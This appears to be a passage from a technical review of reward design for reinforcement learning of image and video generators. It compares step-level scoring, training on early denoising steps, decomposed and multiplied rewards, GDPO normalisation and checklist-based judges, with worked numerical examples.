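In a longer run with GenEval as the reward, the score reached 0.87 after 400 GPU hours, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. But the original Flow-GRPO experiments eventually reached 0.95, so this result is evidence that the method learns faster, not that it produces a better final generator.

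Scoring every step adds work to each iteration. Savani and colleagues complete each unfinished image in five deterministic steps, so an image generated in ten steps needs 50 more. They report that generation time increases 1.8 to 2.4 times, but in their own timings for ImageReward it rises from 7.9 to 29.8 seconds, or 3.8 times. They report that training still took 20 to 40% less time overall because it needed fewer iterations.

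Both teams tested only images. For a video with 20 denoising steps, five-step completions would add 100 steps to every rollout, and full completions, as in TP-GRPO, would add 210. The completions can run in parallel, but they still need the hardware, and generating rollouts already takes a large part of the compute used to train on video.

### Which steps settle the solution

If some steps matter much more than others, training could concentrate on those without scoring any unfinished video. Savani and colleagues give a reason to expect that early steps determine the layout. Broad shapes carry more energy in natural images than fine details do, while the added noise is equally strong at every scale. For a pattern that repeats k times across the image, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

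((1 − t) / t)² / k^α

where α is positive and t is the share of noise in the mixture. If α is 2, a pattern with k = 1 is as clear at t = 0.8 as a pattern with k = 10 is at t = 0.29. The generator can therefore settle broad shapes long before fine details are visible. In line with this, the average size of the gains in PickScore was largest in the early steps.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined what a video generator predicts during denoising. Subtracting t times the predicted direction from the mixture gives the generator's current estimate of the clean video. In a maze task, the early estimates contain several possible paths, most of which fade during the middle steps. Of 200 examples from a range of tasks, 72% contained several candidate solutions or overlapping states at some stage. *VBVR-Pro* found the same pattern in another video generator and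 in a model that produces images and text.

These overlapping paths could cause errors when a verifier scores early estimates directly. If one of several faint lines reaches the goal, the estimate might pass a test for a connected path, much as the filled maze did in VideoRLVR. Completing the video before scoring it should reduce this problem but takes more computation.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* also reports that disrupting all frames with noise at a single denoising step cut the generator's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while disrupting a single frame at every step did much less harm. Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that the solution develops across denoising steps and not from frame to frame. But the comparison is uneven, because the generator can restore one damaged frame from its neighbours and has no intact frames to use when all are damaged.

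The effect of the noise peaked around steps 20 to 30 and then declined, which is the more useful result for training. If the generator took 50 steps, as is common for this family of models, the solution settled around the middle of denoising.

### Training on the early steps only

Zhu and colleagues use this idea in VideoRLVR. They generate each video with 20 denoising steps, but they add random noise only in the first 10 and update the generator only on those steps. Those 10 steps still all receive the same advantage, that of the finished video. The table compares maze results for this method and for training on all 20 steps.

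| Steps trained | Time per update | Success rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 156 s | 72.3% | 84.6 |
| First 10 | 93.5 s | 72.2% | 84.4 |

The shorter method took 40% less time, and the success rates differ by one maze in 1,000. Generating the videos still takes all 20 steps, so the time did not fall by half. If each trained step takes the same time, the two timings imply about 6 seconds per trained step and 31 seconds for everything else.

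The best number of steps varies between tasks. In the camera experiments, training on the first 3 of 14 steps gave lower errors than training on the first 1 or 5. Tong and colleagues found that random sampling at 8 steps of a 10-step image process worked slightly better than at all 10, but performance fell sharply with only 4. These step counts are not directly comparable, because the schedules remove noise at different rates. A reward for well-formed letters may need later steps than a reward for the route through a maze.

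Zhu and colleagues trained on the first 10 steps for all three kinds of puzzle, but compared this with training on all 20 steps only for mazes. Reinforcement learning raised the maze success rate by just 6.1 percentage points over SFT. They also did not train on the last 10 steps alone. If that worked equally well, the saving would come from training on fewer steps, regardless of whether they were early or late.

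## Decomposability: scoring separate aspects separately

A decomposed reward gives each aspect of a video, such as the ball's route or the walls of the maze, its own score, called a component below. Components can show what went wrong in a video, whereas scoring frames or denoising steps separately can show when it went wrong.

Decomposability is different from density. Precision, the share of the route completed before the first error, is often dense even though it is a single score. A reward with two components can be sparse if each is pass or fail and every video in a group fails both. The two properties often occur together, though, because adding up 20 yes-or-no checks can give 21 different totals.

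Researchers can also report a reward's components separately in a results table but still combine them into one score before the update. Suppose the route has a weight of 0.5 and the layout a weight of 0.2. A video that scores 0.4 for its route and 1.0 for its layout gets a reward of 0.40, and so does a video that scores 0.6 and 0.5. GRPO therefore treats them as equally good, although the first has a better layout and the second has a better route.

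### Route and walls in *Wan-R1*

The maze reward in *Wan-R1* is a weighted sum of exact match, precision and maze fidelity:

R = 0.3·R_EM + 0.5·R_PR + 0.2·R_MF

Exact match is 1 when precision is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it adds no information to precision. Both score the route, with exact match adding a bonus for finishing it, so the reward separates two aspects rather than three.

The second aspect is the layout. Maze fidelity compares the background of M sampled frames with the background of the first frame:

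R_MF = average over the M frames of (1 − changed pixels / compared pixels)

A pixel counts as changed if it differs from the first frame by more than a threshold τ. If 5% of the background has changed in every sampled frame, fidelity is 0.95.

Liu and colleagues say this term stops the generator from earning high route scores by removing walls, but the generator has little to gain from doing so under this reward. The reference route crosses no walls, so a ball that takes a shortcut through a missing wall leaves the route and loses precision. Removing walls would be more useful under a reward for reaching the goal by any route.

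The fidelity term also barely penalises small changes. If a wall segment covers 0.5% of the background and disappears for half of the video, fidelity falls by 0.0025 and the reward by 0.0005. One more correct step in a ten-step maze adds at least 0.05, a hundred times as much. The term penalises changes to the whole picture far more, so it mainly measures general stability.

No published experiment isolates the effect of the fidelity term. One row in the comparison of rewards is labelled with precision and exact match but not fidelity. However, all four of its results are identical to those of the main model, which supposedly used all three components. The label may be shorthand for all three, or the main model may have been trained without the fidelity term.

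Fidelity rose from 91.2% to 94.1% on regular mazes and from 93.3% to 94.9% on TrapField, but fell from 94.1% to 73.0% on Sokoban. The table applies the stated weights to the average Sokoban results before and after reinforcement learning.

| Component | Weight | Before | After | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.3 | 4.2% | 30.6% | +0.079 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 44.3% | 46.9% | +0.013 |
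| Maze fidelity | 0.2 | 94.1% | 73.0% | −0.042 |
| Total | | | | +0.050 |

If the reward did include fidelity, the generator's total reward still rose, because the gain in exact match added almost twice as much as the loss in fidelity subtracted. A weighted sum allows a gain in one aspect to outweigh a loss in another. We can't tell from these numbers whether the damage helped the generator find the route. It may have been a side effect that the penalty was too small to prevent.

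The movement of boxes is unlikely to explain the decrease. Pushing a box to a new cell changes only two cells, about 3% of an 8×8 board, and the generator reached the player's goal about as often before training as after. Liu and colleagues write that the decrease "warrants further investigation" but see no systematic loss of quality.

### Adding and multiplying scores

VideoRLVR uses both sums and products. For FlowFree, Zhu and colleagues add four components:

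R = 0.15·valid paths + 0.35·endpoints kept + 0.30·connectivity + 0.20·fill

The first component measures whether paths join the pairs of dots, and the second measures whether the original dots remain. Connectivity measures whether each colour forms one connected region, and fill measures how much of the grid the paths cover.

A video that leaves the grid unchanged keeps every endpoint, so it earns at least 0.35. If the dots count as filled cells, it would earn another 0.08 on a 5×5 grid with five colours, where the dots cover 10 of the 25 cells.

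The Sokoban reward is the average of the score for boxes on targets and the share of transitions between frames that obey the rules. A motionless video might earn 0.5, depending on how the program scores transitions in which nothing moves, which Zhu and colleagues don't specify. Their videos have 80 transitions, and their solutions have at most 60 moves, with one move per transition. If still transitions counted as illegal, even a perfect 60-move solution would score only 0.75 for its moves. The program therefore probably either counts them as legal, which gives a motionless video 0.5, or skips them, which leaves a motionless video with no transitions to score.

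Free credit does no harm when every video in a group gets it, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. It does harm when a video can lose the credit by attempting a solution. A FlowFree video that fills half the grid and connects a quarter of the colours, but completes no valid path and overwrites half the dots, earns 0.175 + 0.075 + 0.10 = 0.35, which is no better than a video that does nothing. SFT reduces the risk that GRPO will reinforce doing nothing, because GRPO can only reinforce videos the generator produces, and a generator that has learned to draw paths rarely leaves the grid untouched.

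Multiplying the four components would remove the free credit. An unchanged grid contains no valid path, so its product would be 0.

VideoRLVR multiplies the two maze components, one for connecting start to goal and one for avoiding walls. Zhu and colleagues argue that a product separates rewards more sharply within a group and so gives more informative advantages. A wider spread alone can't make advantages more informative, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every video in a group has a perfect score on at least one component, the product equals the other component and the average equals 0.5 plus half of that component, so both give the same advantages.

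The two methods differ when a video falls short on both components. The scores below are invented.

| Video | Connectivity | Wall respect | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.93 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Half the route, through several walls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.93 | 0.25 | −0.49 |
| Half the route, no walls crossed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.40 | 0.50 | +0.26 |
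| Whole route, one wall clipped | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | +1.46 | 0.90 | +1.47 |

The average gives an empty maze the same score as a clumsy attempt, whereas the product ranks the attempt higher. This is an advantage, but Zhu and colleagues did not train a generator on added maze scores, so its effect on learning is unknown. The product also does not penalize the filled maze, which earns full marks on both components.

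Multiplying the components makes the reward 0 whenever any one of them is 0, however well the video scores on the others. Suppose each of the four FlowFree components is above 0 in half of the videos, independently of the others. Only one video in 16 then has a product above 0, and about 36% of groups of 16 videos contain no such video. In practice the components tend to rise together, which reduces the problem, but a generator that solves 2.4% of its puzzles may often produce no valid path.

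A compromise would be to add the components that measure progress and multiply the sum by the component that penalizes damage. For FlowFree, the reward could be the share of endpoints kept, multiplied by a weighted sum of the scores for valid paths, connectivity and fill. An unchanged grid would then score close to zero, while a partly finished one would still receive some reward.

### Why weights do not set influence

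When the reward is a weighted sum of components, each component's influence within a group depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation in that group. A component with the same value for every video in the group has no influence, however large its weight.

In FlowFree, keeping the endpoints has the largest weight, 0.35, while fill has a weight of 0.2. But if nearly every video keeps the endpoints, that component might have a standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with 0.2 for fill. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.007 for endpoints and 0.04 for fill, so fill would have almost six times as much influence despite its smaller weight.

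This is partly desirable, because a generator that already keeps the endpoints needs no further training to do so. It becomes a problem when the component that varies most is measured badly or matters least. If the ball makes the same wrong turn in every sample of a maze group, the layout score alone determines the advantages, despite its weight of 0.2.

The weights can be misleading in methods other than GRPO too. Liu and colleagues built VideoReward and also trained a smaller reward model that scores partly denoised videos for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. To steer a generator without training it, they follow the gradient of a weighted sum of these three scores at each denoising step. They then counted how often VideoReward scored the steered video higher than an unsteered one.

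| Weights (visual, motion, match) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 68.9% | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

In the second row, prompt match has 80% of the weight but the lowest win rate. The weights do move the results in the expected direction, so users can adjust them by trial and error but can't tell from the weights alone how much of each quality they will get.

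### Normalising each component first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a change that gives the weights a more predictable meaning. For each component, GDPO calculates a separate advantage within the group. It then adds these with their weights:

A = w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + … + wₙ·Aₙ

Finally, it rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts instead of within each group, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

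Suppose a group has two rollouts, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one rollout fails both. Standard GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other rollout passes one test or both. Before rescaling across the batch, GDPO gives −1 and +1 if it passes one test, and −2 and +2 if it passes both.

However, GDPO does not preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues say it would produce non-zero advantages for the three rollouts below, which all pass one test.

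| Rollout | Test A | Test B | Advantage for A | Advantage for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

The advantages for each test are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel. This happens whenever every rollout passes exactly one of two tests, because a rollout's advantage on one test is then the negative of its advantage on the other. Like standard GRPO, GDPO ends with one advantage per rollout, so it can still fail to distinguish rollouts with opposite strengths.

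For mazes, separate normalisation would solve one problem but worsen another. GRPO gives the group in which only tiny differences in layout remain as much influence as any other group. Under GDPO with the *Wan-R1* weights, that group's squared advantages average 0.2² = 0.04, compared with about 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 in a group where the unfinished routes also differ, so the layout-only group has roughly a seventh as much influence.

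But in the group where the routes do differ, GDPO also magnifies differences in the layout scores. If the routes range from 20% to 80% complete and the layout scores differ randomly by a few thousandths, the layout has almost no effect on a weighted sum, but under GDPO it accounts for about 14% of the squared advantages, all of it noise. GDPO therefore suits components that a verifier measures accurately.

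The published tests of GDPO cover language models. One test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one score for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs, the model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO was used without dividing by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

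In a second task, models had to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. These results favour GDPO, but they do not support the claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" on accuracy. GDPO kept more answers within the token limit in all 15 comparisons.

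Separate normalisation did not stop the easier component from dominating. With both methods, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, while accuracy fell. Reducing the weight of the length score from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave credit for length only if the answer was correct. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

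| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length credit only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length credit only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making the length score conditional on correctness, which works like multiplying the two, raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 points with GDPO. Each gain was at least as large as the gain from switching from GRPO to GDPO without the condition. Only GDPO with the condition beat the untrained model. How the reward components depend on each other can therefore matter as much as how the method normalises them.

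*APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. A vision-language model checks several points in each generated image, and each check is a component of the reward. This is closer to training an image generator, but the model that GDPO updates still writes text.

### Checklists for open-ended requests

A maze has a known set of aspects to score, but an image request can contain almost anything. *AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For "A blue toilet is on the left. A glowing cluster is on the right", the questions include whether there is a toilet, whether it is blue and whether it is on the left. Others cover quality, such as whether the toilet has a properly formed bowl, tank and base.

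A vision-language judge answers each question about the generated image. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The procedure averages the scores for meaning and for quality separately, then takes their geometric mean:

r = √(meaning × quality)

An image that scores 1.0 for meaning and 0.1 for quality gets 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55. The formula penalises an image that scores poorly on either meaning or quality, but it still takes a plain average of the scores within each, and the update again uses only one number.

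Huang and colleagues give an example of why narrow questions help. They generated two images for "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", one right and one wrong. The judge gave both images an overall score of 0.848. When asked whether the tree partially hid the bench, it gave the wrong image 0.592 and the right one 0.914.

The training results are consistent with the pair of images, which is weak evidence on its own. The table compares the checklist with VIEScore, a method in which the same judge gives an overall score. BAGEL is a model that produces both text and images, and TIIF-Bench measures how well images follow short and long instructions.

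| Generator | Reward | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 74.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Overall score | 76.2 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Checklist | 79.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
| BAGEL | None | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| BAGEL | Overall score | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| BAGEL | Checklist | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

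The checklist did better in five of the six comparisons and trailed by 0.2 points in the other. Three results fell below their starting values, all of them after training on the overall score.

Some of this advantage comes from using probabilities. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with yes-or-no answers, BAGEL's GenEval score fell from 85.1 to 84.0, still above the 81.7 from the overall score. Probabilities therefore explain about a third of the gap. The checklist also averages many judgements, which reduces random error.

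The best evidence for splitting requests finely comes from a test that merged the questions into at most ten broader ones per request. BAGEL's results on TIIF-Bench hardly changed, but its GenEval score fell to 81.1. Training with the merged questions lowered its accuracy on spatial relations from 71.0 to 63.0 and on counting from 74.0 to 71.8, while training with the full list raised them to 74.3 and 82.5.

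The evidence for the quality questions is weaker. Adding them to the questions about meaning raised the TIIF-Bench scores by about two points and the GenEval score by 0.1. Both benchmarks mainly test whether an image follows its prompt, so these gains are weak support for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality questions prevent images that are correct but visually degraded. When people compared images for 200 prompts, they preferred the quality of the trained model's images in 43% of cases and the original BAGEL's in 39%, a difference that could be due to chance.

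Rewards for text can be split in a similar way. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores open-ended answers for content and style. A program can check the content by looking for key terms from a reference answer, while a language model judges the style. Scoring aspects separately lets developers use a verifier where one exists and a learned judge only for the rest.

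### Separate preferences for quality, motion and prompt match

VideoReward applies the same idea to preferences. Even when trained on separate labels, a reward model can mix the scores together internally. Earlier models often calculated every score at the end of the input, after the video and the prompt, so the same video could get a different visual quality score when paired with a different prompt. Liu and colleagues call this context leakage.

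VideoReward processes its input in order, so each position can use only what comes before it. The model scores visual quality and motion quality at two positions between the video and the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those scores. It scores how well the video matches the prompt at a third position, after the prompt.

For direct preference optimisation, Liu and colleagues ranked the videos by the equal-weight average of the three scores. They compared two versions of the method, one in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model faded at high noise levels and one in which it stayed constant. The table shows how often the trained generator scored higher than the original on one set of prompts.

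| Penalty | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 69.3% |
| Constant | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 80.1% |

The separate scores show that the generator trained with the fading penalty made videos that matched the prompt less well than the original's in most comparisons. The average alone suggests that the generator improved. Both versions trained on the same combined score, so reporting the scores separately made the failure visible but didn't prevent it. The scores come from VideoReward, so they can't show faults that VideoReward misses.

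Developers can also train on one aspect alone. *SkyReels-V2* (2025) uses preference training mainly for motion quality and leaves visual quality and prompt match to other stages. This avoids choosing weights, but an aspect left out of the reward can get worse. When Liu and colleagues steered videos using only visual and motion quality, the videos won 26.7% of comparisons on prompt match.

### When every part passes but the whole fails

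Scoring aspects separately assumes that an output is good if its parts are good. This assumption fails when the prompt specifies how the parts relate to each other. For the prompt "a blue toilet on the left", an image with a blue toilet on the right and a white one on the left could pass both "Is the toilet blue?" and "Is the toilet on the left?". Similarly, a video of a woman opening a door and then picking up a cup passes a check for each event, even if the prompt specified the opposite order.

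In these cases, a question about the relation, such as whether the toilet on the left is blue, would reveal the mistake. But it is hard to know in advance which relations matter. A request with ten elements has 45 pairs, and asking about every pair would mean asking many irrelevant questions.

Some aspects can't be judged separately. VideoReward's motion score can't use the prompt, which prevents context leakage but also removes context that the score needs. Because the score rewards stability, it would probably be lower for a video whose prompt asks for a shaky handheld camera. Similarly, a question about realistic fur suits a photograph of a cat but not a painting with visible brushstrokes. Huang and colleagues write the quality questions for each request and filter out unsuitable ones, which should avoid the most obvious conflicts.

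Averaging the scores for separate aspects can make a failure of the whole output look minor. Suppose the boxes in a Sokoban video jump onto their targets in a single illegal transition and nothing else moves. If still transitions count as legal, the video scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 79/80, or 0.994, almost as much as a real solution. Similarly, if images have an independent 95% chance of passing each of ten checklist questions, their average score is 0.95, but about 40% of them fail at least one question.

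A reward can also include a component that gives credit only if every part passes. *Wan-R1* uses exact match this way, not to score a separate aspect but to distinguish a finished route from one that is nearly right. A bonus for passing every question on a checklist would likewise distinguish a correct image from a nearly correct one, provided that the list includes the relations that matter and the judge rarely rejects a correct image.
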